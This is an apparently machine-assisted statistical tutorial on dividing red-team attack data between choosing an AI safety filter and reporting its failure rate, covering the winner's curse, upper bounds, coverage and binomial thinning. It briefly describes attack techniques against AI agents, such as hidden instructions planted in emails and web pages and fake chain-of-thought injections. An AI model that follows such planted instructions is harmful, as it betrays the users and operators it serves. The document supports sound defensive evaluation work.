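# Splitting Red-Team Attack Data to Choose a Safety Filter and Report Its Failure Rate

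## Attack counts, safety filters and the rate to be reported

Red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how people could make it cause harm. The attackers may be employees, contractors, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models. Most exercises end in an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. Developers also surround their systems with safety filters, which are classifiers or rules that block harmful inputs or outputs. Red-team data then do two jobs: they help a developer choose among candidate filters, and they supply the failure rate that the developer reports for the filter it chose. (The failure rate is the probability that an attempt gets past the filter. The attack success rate in a test is only an estimate of it.)

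Using the same data to choose a safety filter and to report its failure rate makes the reported rate too low on average. The filter with the fewest recorded failures ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because of luck that won't carry over to new attacks. The usual remedy is to split the data into a selection set, used only to choose the filter, and a test set, used only to report its failure rate. The best split depends on what a red-team log contains and how its counts vary from one test to the next.

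### What a red-team log contains

Each row of a log describes one attempt, which is a single try of one attack against the system. A complete row contains the attacker, the attack family (the technique, such as presenting a request as role play), the text of the attempt and a verdict of success or failure.

In real logs, it can be unclear which attempts to count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant hidden instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). But participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of those attempts, and the published rates treat the rest as failures. Dividing by the attempts submitted for a verdict would give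 12.8%. Some logs have no clear denominator. In the contest behind *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), the organisers logged every solved challenge with a timestamp, user, team and challenge identity, but their only proxy for attempts was the number of times players launched a challenge.

Attack families are usually labeled after the attacks have been made. Dziemian et al. had a language model tag the submissions, reduced the tags to 27 strategies, and then assigned about four to each attempt. Such families overlap, so their success counts add up to more than the total number of successes.

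The verdict is the least reliable entry. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic judges over the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One author, labelling by hand, found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. For a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and up as successes gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. No split of the data can correct this, so a developer has to choose the judge and the cutoff before comparing filters.

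### Choosing, then reporting

A developer may use the log to pick a filter to deploy or, to see where the system is weakest, to pick the attack family it will treat as the worst. It then reports a rate for the filter or family it picked.

Sometimes the candidate filters' attack success rates differ so much that chance hardly affects which one looks best. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compared filters on prompts sampled from earlier red teaming. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with harmlessness training alone, 2% with a filter on inputs, and 0.5% with filters on both inputs and outputs.

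Small differences between filters can be noise. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), a small student project, compared 48 combinations of system prompts and filter settings on the same 50 malware prompts. With no extra system prompt, 22 of the 50 attacks succeeded under the "mild" filter and 19 under the "strict" one. But the strict filter blocks a response only when the classifier's estimated probability of harm is at least 0.8, while the mild one blocks from 0.5, so on identical responses the strict filter could not have let fewer attacks through. Unless the paper has the two thresholds the wrong way round, the three-prompt gap must come from the model writing different answers on the two runs, and a developer who chose "strict" because of it would be relying on noise. The project's grid search also measures the best settings' rates on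 the same prompts used to select them.

### How much counts vary

Suppose that 40 attackers make 50 attempts each, and that a developer replays the 2,000 attempts through ten candidate filters. Every filter has a true failure rate of exactly 5%, but the developer sees only how many attempts succeed against each one. Any differences between these counts are due to chance, so the correct rate to report is 5% whichever filter the developer chooses.

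In the simplest version, all the outcomes are independent. Two events A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Two given attempts would both get past a filter with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Assuming independence favors the developer, because attempts by the same attacker tend to succeed or fail together, and an attack that gets past one filter will often get past the next.

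With n independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the number of successes X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of ways to place k successes among n attempts. The expected count is np, which is 100 for each filter in the example. The variance is the average squared distance from that expectation:

Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²]

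The variance of the binomial is np(1 − p), here 95. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 9.7, which is the typical distance between a filter's count and the expected count. Roughly 19 times in 20, a filter's count will fall between 81 and 119, so its measured attack success rate will be between about 4% and 6%.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing the worst attack family. Dziemian and colleagues' most successful strategy, fake chain of thought (planting invented reasoning steps for the agent to continue), succeeded in 4.3% of 13,878 tagged entries, and the second most successful in 4.1% of 13,494. If the entries were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.24 percentage points, which is larger than the observed gap. Even with samples of this size, the log doesn't show which of the two is worse.

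A different formula suits a log that holds successes without a firm number of tries. The Poisson distribution needs only the expected count, λ:

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The Poisson distribution's variance is also λ. It is close to the binomial when attempts are many and successes rare. With λ = 100 the variance is 100, compared with 95 for the binomial above. Discoveries of serious vulnerabilities are a natural case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four filter systems by high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-team queries. The query total depends on a judgement about who was really attacking, because it includes only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who had joined the bounty programme for other purposes.

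Covariance measures whether two counts tend to be high or low together:

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) (Y − E[Y])]

Independent counts have zero covariance, though dependent counts can too. Covariance also enters the variance of a sum, Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y). For example, the successes and failures of one filter over the 2,000 attempts each have variance 95, and their covariance is −95 because every extra success means one fewer failure. The variance of their sum is therefore 95 + 95 − 190 = 0, since the sum is always 2,000.

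The covariance between the count used to choose a filter and the count used to report its failure rate measures how much good luck in the choice also affects the reported rate. It is zero if the two counts are independent, and 95, the full variance of the count, if the developer uses the same count for both.

### An upper bound, and the rule of three

Someone who relies on a filter cares mostly about how bad its failure rate might be. The one-sided 95% upper bound gives a figure for that. After x successes in n attempts, it is the rate u at which a count of x or lower would turn up only 5% of the time:

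P(X ≤ x) = 0.05 when p = u

For 100 successes in 2,000 attempts, u is about 5.9%. The bound's merit is its coverage, the proportion of repeated tests in which it is at or above the true rate. For a filter fixed in advance, coverage is at least 95%. Many papers give the two-sided Wilson interval, which is 4.1% to 6.0% for the same data. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *CORTEX*, use it for attack success rates and note that its coverage is approximate and that correlated attempts make it less meaningful.

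If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound u on the success rate satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and the approximation is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the zero-success bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% harm rate at this confidence level takes 299 clean prompts, compared with 300 under the rule of three.

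If an attacker in the example fails all 50 times, this shows only that the filter's failure rate is probably below 5.8%. A filter with a 5% failure rate would produce such a run about one time in thirteen. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 attempts with no successful attack. Those attempts would also have to be independent, or close to it, so fifty rewordings of one prompt would not count as fifty trials.

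### A failure rate of what?

A reported failure rate of 5% is incomplete without a population of attacks and a way of weighting them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity that depends on the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under, the criterion for success and how individual outcomes are combined. Kaur similarly points out that changing the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule changes the measured rate even though the model stays the same.

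The population of attacks can affect the reported rate more than anything else. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 8.5% of all attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When the organisers replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked against at least one model, 45% succeeded on it. Both figures are sound, but they describe different sets of attacks. The ranking also changed. Gemini was the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but Qwen3 VL 235B did worse on the replayed attacks, at 53%. For a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low), *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls for harmful requests that represent what misusers would ask for, and red-teamers who are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for.

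Weighting is easier to overlook. Say that a filter faces two cases, a case being one harmful request that attackers try to get answered. Attackers make 400 attempts on case A and succeed 4 times, or 1%. They make 100 attempts on case B and succeed 20 times, or 20%. Pooling the attempts gives 24 out of 500, which is 4.8%. Averaging the two cases gives 10.5%. In Dinu and Zeba's notation, with cᵢ successes in nᵢ attempts on case i and N cases:

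pooled rate = Σcᵢ / Σnᵢ

case-weighted rate = (1/N) Σ(cᵢ/nᵢ)

The pooled rate is the chance that the next attempt succeeds if attempts keep arriving four to one in favour of case A. The case-weighted rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a case picked at random. Both rates are valid, but readers can't tell which one "4.8%" is unless the developer says so.

Published figures have the same ambiguity. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a success rate of 5.7% for direct attacks on AI agents, 27.1% for indirect ones (where the instructions arrive through outside data) and 12.7% overall. If the overall rate simply pools the two kinds of session, about a third of the sessions were indirect. Had half been indirect, the overall rate would have been 16.4%, even with equally robust models. Combining repeated tries also changes the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues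 calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

In the 40-attacker example, each attacker makes 50 attempts, so the pooled rate equals the average over attackers and the weighting problem doesn't arise. Actual red teams are rarely so even. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 15% of the participants made about 80% of the attacks.

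### False alarms need their own data

A filter that blocks everything has a failure rate of zero but is useless, so a developer also has to keep false alarms on harmless traffic low. The 2,000 attacks in the example include no harmless traffic, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%, measured on production traffic, and the follow-up paper reports refusal rates for its four systems from their first week in deployment. Benchmarks that contain both safe and unsafe items are an alternative. *TRACE* (2026) covers 18 guardrail models. One of the better-balanced models, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones.

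In the example, all ten filters have already met a limit on false alarms, measured on separate data. If the developer also wants to publish a false-alarm rate for the chosen filter, they need to split the harmless data as well as the attacks, because a filter can do well on either by chance.

### Dividing a count

The obvious way to divide attack data is to put some attempts in the selection set and the rest in the test set. Thinning instead randomly divides an observed count into parts that add up to it and are independent if the count follows a stated distribution. Searches of arXiv and the web found no work that thins red-team counts, so the application to safety filters has to be built from statistical theorems and published red-team data.

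Neighbouring fields use similar methods. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, divide benchmark tasks into halves, rank language models on one half and rescore them on the other, though they do this to check a different correction. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews Poisson thinning, which is commonly used to split gene-expression counts. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) notes that thinning can divide a binomial count of many yes-or-no outcomes but not a single outcome, which matters for red-team logs.

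## Why the best-looking filter's failure rate is understated

All ten filters in the example have a true failure rate of 5%, but the developer will almost always report a lower rate for the one it picks. It picks the filter with the fewest successful attacks, and the chance that all ten filters have at least the expected 100 successful attacks is about 0.13%.

Statisticians call this error selection bias, or the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis: someone who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased (correct on average).

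### Where the bias comes from

Write pᵢ for the true failure rate of filter i and p̂ᵢ for its observed rate. Let s be the filter with the lowest observed rate, which the developer selects, and b the filter with the lowest true rate. Then p̂ₛ ≤ p̂_b, because s has the lowest observed rate, and pₛ ≥ p_b, because b has the lowest true rate. Subtracting gives

p̂ₛ − pₛ ≤ p̂_b − p_b

The test doesn't affect which filter is truly best, so b is fixed in advance and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the error in the rate the developer reports, therefore averages zero or less, and it averages less than zero whenever chance can put another filter ahead of b. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives this proof for the highest of several values. The proof doesn't require the filters' results to be independent or their errors to follow any particular distribution.

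The size of the bias does depend on the distribution. The standard error of an observed rate is its typical distance from the true rate, and for one filter in the example it is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points

With 2,000 attempts, the observed rates are close to normally distributed. If the ten filters' results are independent, the chance that all ten observed rates lie above a given value is the tenth power of the chance for one filter. The lowest rate is therefore on average 1.54 standard errors, or 0.75 percentage points, below the mean. For a filter that fails 5% of the time, the developer will on average report about 4.25%, or 85 successful attacks instead of 100.

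A release limit can cause the same understatement even when a developer has only one filter. Suppose the developer will ship the filter only if its observed failure rate is 4.5% or lower. A filter with a true rate of 5% passes about one time in six, and when it passes, its observed rate averages about 4.3%. Results from shipped filters alone therefore tend to understate their true failure rates.

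### More candidates and smaller tests

The bias grows with the number of filters, though more and more slowly:

| Filters compared | Average shortfall of the lowest rate, in standard errors | Average rate reported when every true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.73% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.59% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.43% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.25% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.09% |

Going from one filter to two adds 0.27 points to the bias, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.16. These figures assume normally distributed errors. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) cites a bound that holds for any distribution. If M candidates are equally good and have equal standard errors, the bias is at most √(M − 1) standard errors, which is three standard errors for ten candidates.

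The number of attempts matters as much, because the standard error is inversely proportional to its square root. With 500 attempts per filter instead of 2,000, the standard error doubles and the average reported rate falls to about 3.5%. The error is especially large when there are many candidates and each gets a small test. In one of van Hasselt's simulations, 1,000 advertisements all had a true click rate of 50%, and each was shown to 100 visitors. The highest observed click rate averaged more than 15 percentage points above the true rate.

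Tuning a filter over many rounds against the same attacks can understate its failure rate further. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect for language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of tasks. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 16 selection tasks, the gain from rewrites accepted in the first round was overstated by 9.1 points on average, and the total gain by the end of the runs, after 11 to 20 rounds, was overstated by 13.6 points. With 256 tasks the figures were 0.1 and 1.7 points. Their noise model predicted the first-round averages fairly well (9.0 points for 16 tasks), though it was off by several points in individual settings. A table like the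 one above covers only a single choice, so it isn't reliable for a developer who reuses an attack log for twenty rounds of tuning.

### When the bias is small

Equal true rates are the worst case. If one filter is much better than the others, it will win almost every time, and a filter that always wins is in effect fixed in advance. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three candidates whose true values were evenly spaced, but an error in their simulation made the bias seem to fade much too quickly. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

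| Gap between neighbouring candidates, in standard errors | Bias, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article had 0.22 for a gap of one standard error and 0.05 for a gap of two. These old numbers are still easy to come across because Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them.

Suppose a developer tests three filters on 2,000 attempts each, and their true failure rates are 4.5%, 5% and 5.5%. Neighboring rates are about one standard error apart, so the developer picks the best filter roughly three times in four and, on average, understates the chosen filter's rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the true rates were further apart, at 3.5%, 5% and 6.5%, the bias would be a few hundredths of a point.

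The bias also shrinks when the filters face the same attacks, as they do if a developer replays one log through all of them. Smith and Winkler explain this with two equally good candidates, and the same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose two equally good filters each have an observed rate that is equally likely to be one point too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one rate will be too low 75% of the time, and the lower of the two will be half a point too low on average. If the errors always agree, both rates are too low half the time and too high the other half, so choosing between the filters introduces no bias.

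Real filters fall in between. If every pair of filters has correlation r between their observed rates, the expected shortfall for ten filters is 1.54 × √(1 − r) standard errors. With r = 0.5, the developer in the example would report about 4.47% instead of 4.25%. In Hu and Tang's experiments, between 44% and 60% of the noise variance was specific to each candidate and the rest was shared, which corresponds to r between 0.4 and 0.56. Filters built on different principles may share less noise than four rewrites of one instruction. Testing every filter on the same attacks also doesn't correct for a weak sample. If the 2,000 attacks happen to be weak, all ten observed rates will be too low.

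### Two meanings of coverage

Choosing the filter with the lowest count also biases the upper bound downward. For a single filter with a true rate of 5%, the 95% upper bound falls below 5% only if the count is 83 or lower, which happens about 4% of the time. With ten independent filters at that rate, the lowest count is 83 or lower about 35% of the time. If a developer publishes the winner's bound as if it had tested only that filter, the bound's actual coverage is about 65%.

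To restore the 95%, the developer has to decide what it is 95% of. Let Uₛ be the upper bound published for the selected filter. Unconditional coverage means that

P(pₛ ≤ Uₛ) ≥ 0.95

where the probability runs over all repetitions of the whole exercise, whichever filter wins. Conditional coverage means that

P(pₛ ≤ Uₛ | s = k) ≥ 0.95 for every filter k

so the bound must hold 95% of the time among the repetitions in which filter 1 wins, and also among those in which filter 2 wins, and so on. Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, because the overall probability is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how often each filter wins. The reverse doesn't hold, since high coverage when one filter wins can make up for low coverage when another does.

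In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten simulated choosing among 100 candidates using one measurement of each. The measurements were normally distributed around each candidate's true value with a standard deviation of 1. The true value was 0 for 99 candidates, and 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium) or 7 (strong) for the other. They picked the candidate with the highest measurement and computed an ordinary 90% interval for its true value, as if they had chosen it beforehand. Over 2,000 simulated datasets per setting, the interval contained the true value 0.85% of the time with no signal, 77.9% with medium signal and 88.8% with strong signal.

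The first figure is so low because an ordinary 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the measurement. With no signal, it can contain the true value of 0 only if the highest of 100 measurements is below 1.645, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With the strong signal, coverage is almost back to 90% because the same candidate wins nearly every time.

A second simulation shows how the two kinds of coverage come apart. One candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others 0. Neufeld and colleagues compared the ordinary interval with the Bonferroni interval, which is wide enough to cover all the candidates at once with 90% probability:

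| Share of intervals that contain the winner's true value | Ordinary | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| Datasets in which the right candidate won | 93.6% | 100% |
| Datasets in which a wrong candidate won | 0% | 81.1% |

These figures imply that a wrong candidate won in about 9% of the datasets. In those datasets, the Bonferroni interval's coverage fell short of its 90% target, but there were too few of them to pull overall coverage below the target. A wrong candidate can win only if its measurement is exceptionally lucky, so the interval around that measurement is likely to be too high as well.

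Neufeld and colleagues conclude that conditional coverage should usually be the goal. With only unconditional coverage, an analyst who picks the wrong candidate is "wrong twice", about which candidate is best and about how good the chosen one is. This matters especially for safety filters, because people who depend on a deployed filter are exposed to that filter's failure rate, and a bound that would have been sound had a better filter won does not help them. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) makes the related point that an unconditional guarantee averages over the sets of winners that might have been selected and gives no guarantee for the winners actually selected.

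Unconditional coverage is enough for an auditor who reads hundreds of filter evaluations and wants 95% of the published bounds to be right, although the wrong bounds will tend to belong to the developers who deployed the wrong filter. A developer can get conditional coverage while using all its data both to choose a filter and to report its failure rate, by conditioning on the choice, but the interval can be extremely wide when the winner barely beat the runner-up. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the expected width of such intervals is infinite. The method works badly with ten equally good filters, because the winner will beat the runner-up by only about five successes on average.

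*Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a hybrid method, due to Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, that limits the width of the conditional interval by using an interval valid for all candidates at once. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* that this hybrid guarantees only unconditional coverage. Splitting the attempts between selection and testing achieves conditional coverage without extreme widths, but leaves fewer attempts for each.

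### Choosing the worst attack family

When a developer looks for the most dangerous attack family, it picks the highest observed success rate instead of the lowest, so the rate it reports tends to be too high. Suppose the 2,000 attempts against one filter fall into ten families of 200, and every family has a true success rate of 5%. Each family should produce 10 successes, with a standard deviation of about 3. The highest of the ten counts will average about 15, so the developer will report a success rate of about 7.5% for a family that is no more dangerous than the others.

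This error can mislead developers even if it seems to be on the safe side. A developer might fix the filter's apparent weakness against this family, test it on 200 new attacks of the same kind and find a rate near 5%. The fix would seem to have removed a third of the successful attacks, but the rate would have dropped that far without it.

This bias is smaller in large logs. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the success rate of the most successful strategy would have a standard error of 0.17 percentage points if the entries were independent. Even if all 27 strategies had been equally common and equally effective, the top one's measured rate would have been only about a third of a point too high.

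If a developer uses the same counts to pick the filter with the lowest total and then to choose and report that filter's worst family, the total will be too low on average, while choosing the worst family pushes that family's reported rate up. These two biases won't in general cancel out.

### The chosen family and the worst family

The developer can remove the bias in the chosen family's rate by choosing the family on the selection set and measuring its rate on an independent test set. The measured rate is then correct on average for whichever family the developer chose. But that family may not be the worst one, and readers of a safety report will often take the figure as the success rate of the most dangerous family in the log.

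On average the test rate is too low for that purpose. Let p_k be the true success rate of family k, and w_k the probability that the selection set leads the developer to choose family k. Because the test set is independent of the choice, the test rate averages p_k whenever the developer chooses family k. Averaging over all the possible choices gives

E[test rate of the chosen family] = Σ w_k p_k ≤ max p_k

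since the weights w_k add up to 1 and no weighted average can exceed its largest term. The two sides are equal only if the selection set always picks a family that ties for the highest true rate. van Hasselt proves this more generally for cross-validation, which repeats the split several times with different parts of the data and averages the results. Repeating the split therefore doesn't help.

The gap can be large. Suppose that, among the same ten families of 200 attempts, one has a true success rate of 10% and the other nine have 5%. The developer puts 100 attempts from each family in the selection set and 100 in the test set. Each of the nine 5% families has about one chance in 16 of producing 9 or more successes in 100 attempts, so the truly worst family has the most successes in the selection set only about two times in three. The test rate of the chosen family averages about 8.3%.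 Each test rate is a sound estimate for the family tested, but in about a third of repetitions the developer reports a rate of around 5% for its "worst" family while another family in the log has twice that rate.

An upper bound on the chosen family's rate doesn't fix this. If the developer picks one of the 5% families, there is a 44% chance that the test set will contain 4 or fewer successful attacks, which puts the 95% upper bound below 10%. The bound has conditional coverage, but in those cases it is still lower than the worst family's true rate.

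The same inequality applies to filters, with the signs reversed, so the chosen filter's true failure rate is on average at least as high as the best filter's. This matters much less, because the developer deploys the chosen filter and users need to know its failure rate, even if a slightly better filter was available.

No estimator of the highest rate is always unbiased. As van Hasselt explains, a reasonable estimate changes smoothly with the data, but the true maximum has a kink where one family overtakes another, and nobody knows in advance where the true rates lie relative to that kink. The highest observed rate overstates the maximum on average, and splitting understates it. Splitting isn't always more accurate. In a simulation with 30 advertisements whose click rates were spread evenly between 2% and 5%, all the cross-validation estimates van Hasselt tried had a larger bias than the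 highest observed rate. To make a claim about the worst family, a developer needs upper bounds that hold for every family simultaneously, such as Bonferroni bounds, and must report the highest.

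## Binomial thinning when the number of attempts is known

A separate test set corrects the winner's curse only if its count is independent of the count used to choose the filter. A developer with a complete log can get two independent counts by dividing the attempts. Someone who has only the totals, such as 100 successes in 2,000 attempts, can use binomial thinning to get an equivalent pair of counts from a single random draw.

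Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, prove that this works for the binomial and several other distributions. A family of distributions is convolution-closed if adding two independent members gives another member. Binomial counts with the same success rate have this property because the successes in 1,000 attempts plus the successes in another 1,000 are the successes in 2,000. Thinning reverses the addition by drawing two parts that could have produced the total.

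### How to make the draw

Start with x successes in n attempts and a split share ε.

1. Calculate m = εn, the number of attempts that go to the selection set.
2. Fill an urn with n balls, x of them red. Draw m balls without putting any back. The number of red balls drawn is the selection count S.
3. The test count is what remains, T = x − S, out of n − m attempts.

The number of red balls follows the hypergeometric distribution:

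P(S = a | X = x) = C(m, a) C(n − m, x − a) / C(n, x)

Nobody needs a real urn, since statistical software includes this distribution. In R the command for the running example is rhyper(1, 100, 1900, 1000).

With x = 100, n = 2,000 and ε = 0.5, the selection set gets m = 1,000 attempts. The selection count has mean mx/n = 50 and variance

m (x/n) (1 − x/n) (n − m)/(n − 1) ≈ 23.8

so its standard deviation is about 4.9. In roughly 19 draws out of 20 it falls between 41 and 59. If the draw gives 46, the selection set has 46 successes in 1,000 attempts (4.6%) and the test set has 54 in 1,000 (5.4%).

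### Why the two counts are independent

S and T are independent across repetitions of the whole exercise, in which red-teamers make 2,000 new attempts each time and the total changes. They are not independent given the total, since with a total of 100, a selection count of 46 forces a test count of 54.

For the draw to end with S = a and T = b, the total must have been a + b. So

P(S = a, T = b) = P(X = a + b) × P(S = a | X = a + b)

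If X is binomial, the first factor is C(n, a + b) pᵃ⁺ᵇ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ. The second is the hypergeometric probability, C(m, a) C(n − m, b) / C(n, a + b). The term C(n, a + b) cancels, and what remains can be rearranged as

P(S = a, T = b) = [C(m, a) pᵃ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵃ] × [C(n − m, b) pᵇ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻ᵇ]

The first bracket is the binomial probability of a successes in m attempts, and the second is the binomial probability of b successes in n − m attempts. The joint probability is their product, so S and T are independent binomial counts, both with the original success rate p.

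The covariances show how the dependence disappears. For a fixed total, each extra success in the selection set means one fewer in the test set. With a true rate of 5%, this contributes −23.75 to the covariance. But the total also varies between repetitions, with variance 95, and a high total tends to raise both parts. This contributes ε(1 − ε) × 95 = +23.75, which cancels the first term exactly. The cancellation depends on the total varying as much as a binomial count does. (Totals usually vary more when a few attackers make most of the attempts, which a later section deals with.)

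The hypergeometric formula doesn't contain p, so we can split the data even though p is unknown. Once we know the number of successes, knowing which attempts succeeded adds nothing about the rate, so the number of successes is called a sufficient statistic. Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2023) show in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* that every method of dividing data into independent parts without knowing the parameter relies on this property.

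Suppose each of the ten filters in the running example faced its own 2,000 attempts, so that their counts are independent. The developer thins each count in half and picks the filter with the lowest selection count. That count averages about 39 out of 1,000, or 3.9%, which is too low because of the winner's curse. The chosen filter's test count still averages 50 out of 1,000, so the reported failure rate averages 5%, which is correct. Without thinning, the reported rate averaged 4.25%.

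This makes the reported rate less precise. Its standard error rises from 0.49 to 0.69 percentage points, and a test count of 50 in 1,000 gives a 95% upper bound of about 6.3%, compared with 5.9% for 100 in 2,000.

Neufeld and colleagues also tried binomial thinning on a harder problem, choosing how complex a model to fit. They simulated tables of 25,000 binomial counts, each out of 100 trials, in which ten underlying factors determined the success rates. When they fitted and scored models on the same counts, the score kept improving as they added factors, even past ten. When they fitted on 80% of the trials and scored on the other 20%, the average score was best at ten factors. An even split left too little data for fitting to find the weakest factors.

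### The same result as splitting the log

Now suppose the developer does have the log and assigns 1,000 of the 2,000 attempts to the selection set at random, so every group of 1,000 attempts is equally likely. Since 100 of the 2,000 attempts are successes, this is equivalent to drawing from the urn. The number of successes in the selection set therefore has the same hypergeometric distribution as before, regardless of where the successes appear in the log.

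Dharamshi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the opposite direction, by showing that ordinary sample splitting is a special case of thinning. They sort the observations, which discards only their original order, and then assign them to groups at random, with all assignments equally likely. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sorted list is 1,900 failures followed by 100 successes, which contains the same information as the total number of successes.

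Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter. For n attempts, the information about p is n/(p(1 − p)), the inverse of the variance of the observed rate. Neufeld and colleagues prove that thinning and sample splitting both give a share ε of this information to the selection set and 1 − ε to the test set, provided the observations are independent and identically distributed.

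Thinning therefore adds nothing when the log is available. Splitting the log is better because the developer can keep related attempts, such as rewordings of one prompt, together.

Thinning is useful to people who see only published totals. Suppose a developer publishes the number of successes in 200 attempts for each of ten attack families. A reader who wants to know which family is most dangerous can thin each count into a selection half and a test half of 100 attempts each, pick the family with the most successes in the selection half, and report its success rate in the test half. That rate is an unbiased estimate of the chosen family's true success rate, as long as each attempt belongs to only one family.

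The reader has to thin the counts before anyone chooses a filter. If a paper reports only the best of ten filters, with 85 successes in 2,000 attempts, thinning that count gives two parts that average 42.5 successes each, and both rates still average the reported 4.25%. The winning filter's count no longer follows a binomial distribution, and thinning can't undo the earlier selection.

Thinning only once is also important. With a total of 100, the test rate varies from draw to draw and will usually be between 4.1% and 5.9%. Someone who draws ten times and publishes the lowest test rate will on average publish 4.25%, even with a single filter whose observed rate is 5%. Fixing the random seed before looking at any counts, and publishing it, lets others check that this didn't happen.

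### What the method assumes

Binomial thinning requires knowing n, the number of attempts, which can be a problem for red-team data. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, n is about four times as large if it includes attempts that participants never submitted for a verdict. But using the wrong n does little harm when successes are rare. If the larger number is right and the attempts are otherwise binomial, thinning the total number of successes in half with the smaller number gives parts with a correlation of about 0.05. If there is no usable value of n, Poisson thinning is the alternative.

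The split must also put a whole number of attempts in each set. With 2,000 attempts this barely restricts ε. With five attempts, ε can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and with one attempt no split is possible.

The attempts must be independent and have the same probability of success. This doesn't mean that every attack has to be equally strong. If each attempt is an independent draw from one pool of possible attacks, then before the draw it has the same chance of success as any other, and the total is binomial. The rate p then describes the pool. (Whether the pool is what the developer wants to describe is a question for a later section.)

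A total that combines groups of fixed size with different success rates is not binomial. In the earlier example of 400 attempts on case A and 100 on case B, if the true success rates are 1% and 20%, the combined total varies less than a binomial count would. Thinning it in half then gives parts with a correlation of about −0.07. Thinning each case's count separately and then adding up the parts avoids this problem, because each of those counts is binomial.

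### Why a single attempt can't be thinned

A developer might want to find the 20 strongest prompts in a log and report how often those 20 succeed. If every prompt was run once, dividing the log doesn't help, because a prompt in the selection set has no outcome in the test set. Neufeld and colleagues designed thinning for problems of this kind, where each observation has its own parameter. But a prompt run once gives only a single success or failure, a Bernoulli variable, which can't be thinned.

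An obvious way to split the outcome of a single attempt produces two dependent parts. It records a failure as 0 in both parts, and a success as 1 in one part, chosen by a coin toss, and 0 in the other. The parts add up to the outcome, and with a 5% success rate each part is 1 in 2.5% of cases. If they were independent, both would be 1 in 0.0625% of cases, but this never happens.

Dharamshi and colleagues prove that no method can split a single success-or-failure outcome into two independent parts that add up to it, unless one part is constant. If neither part is constant, the first can take at least two values, a < b, and the second at least two, c < d. Because the parts are independent, every combination of these values is possible, so the sum can equal a + c, b + c or b + d. These are three different numbers, but a success-or-failure outcome has only two possible values.

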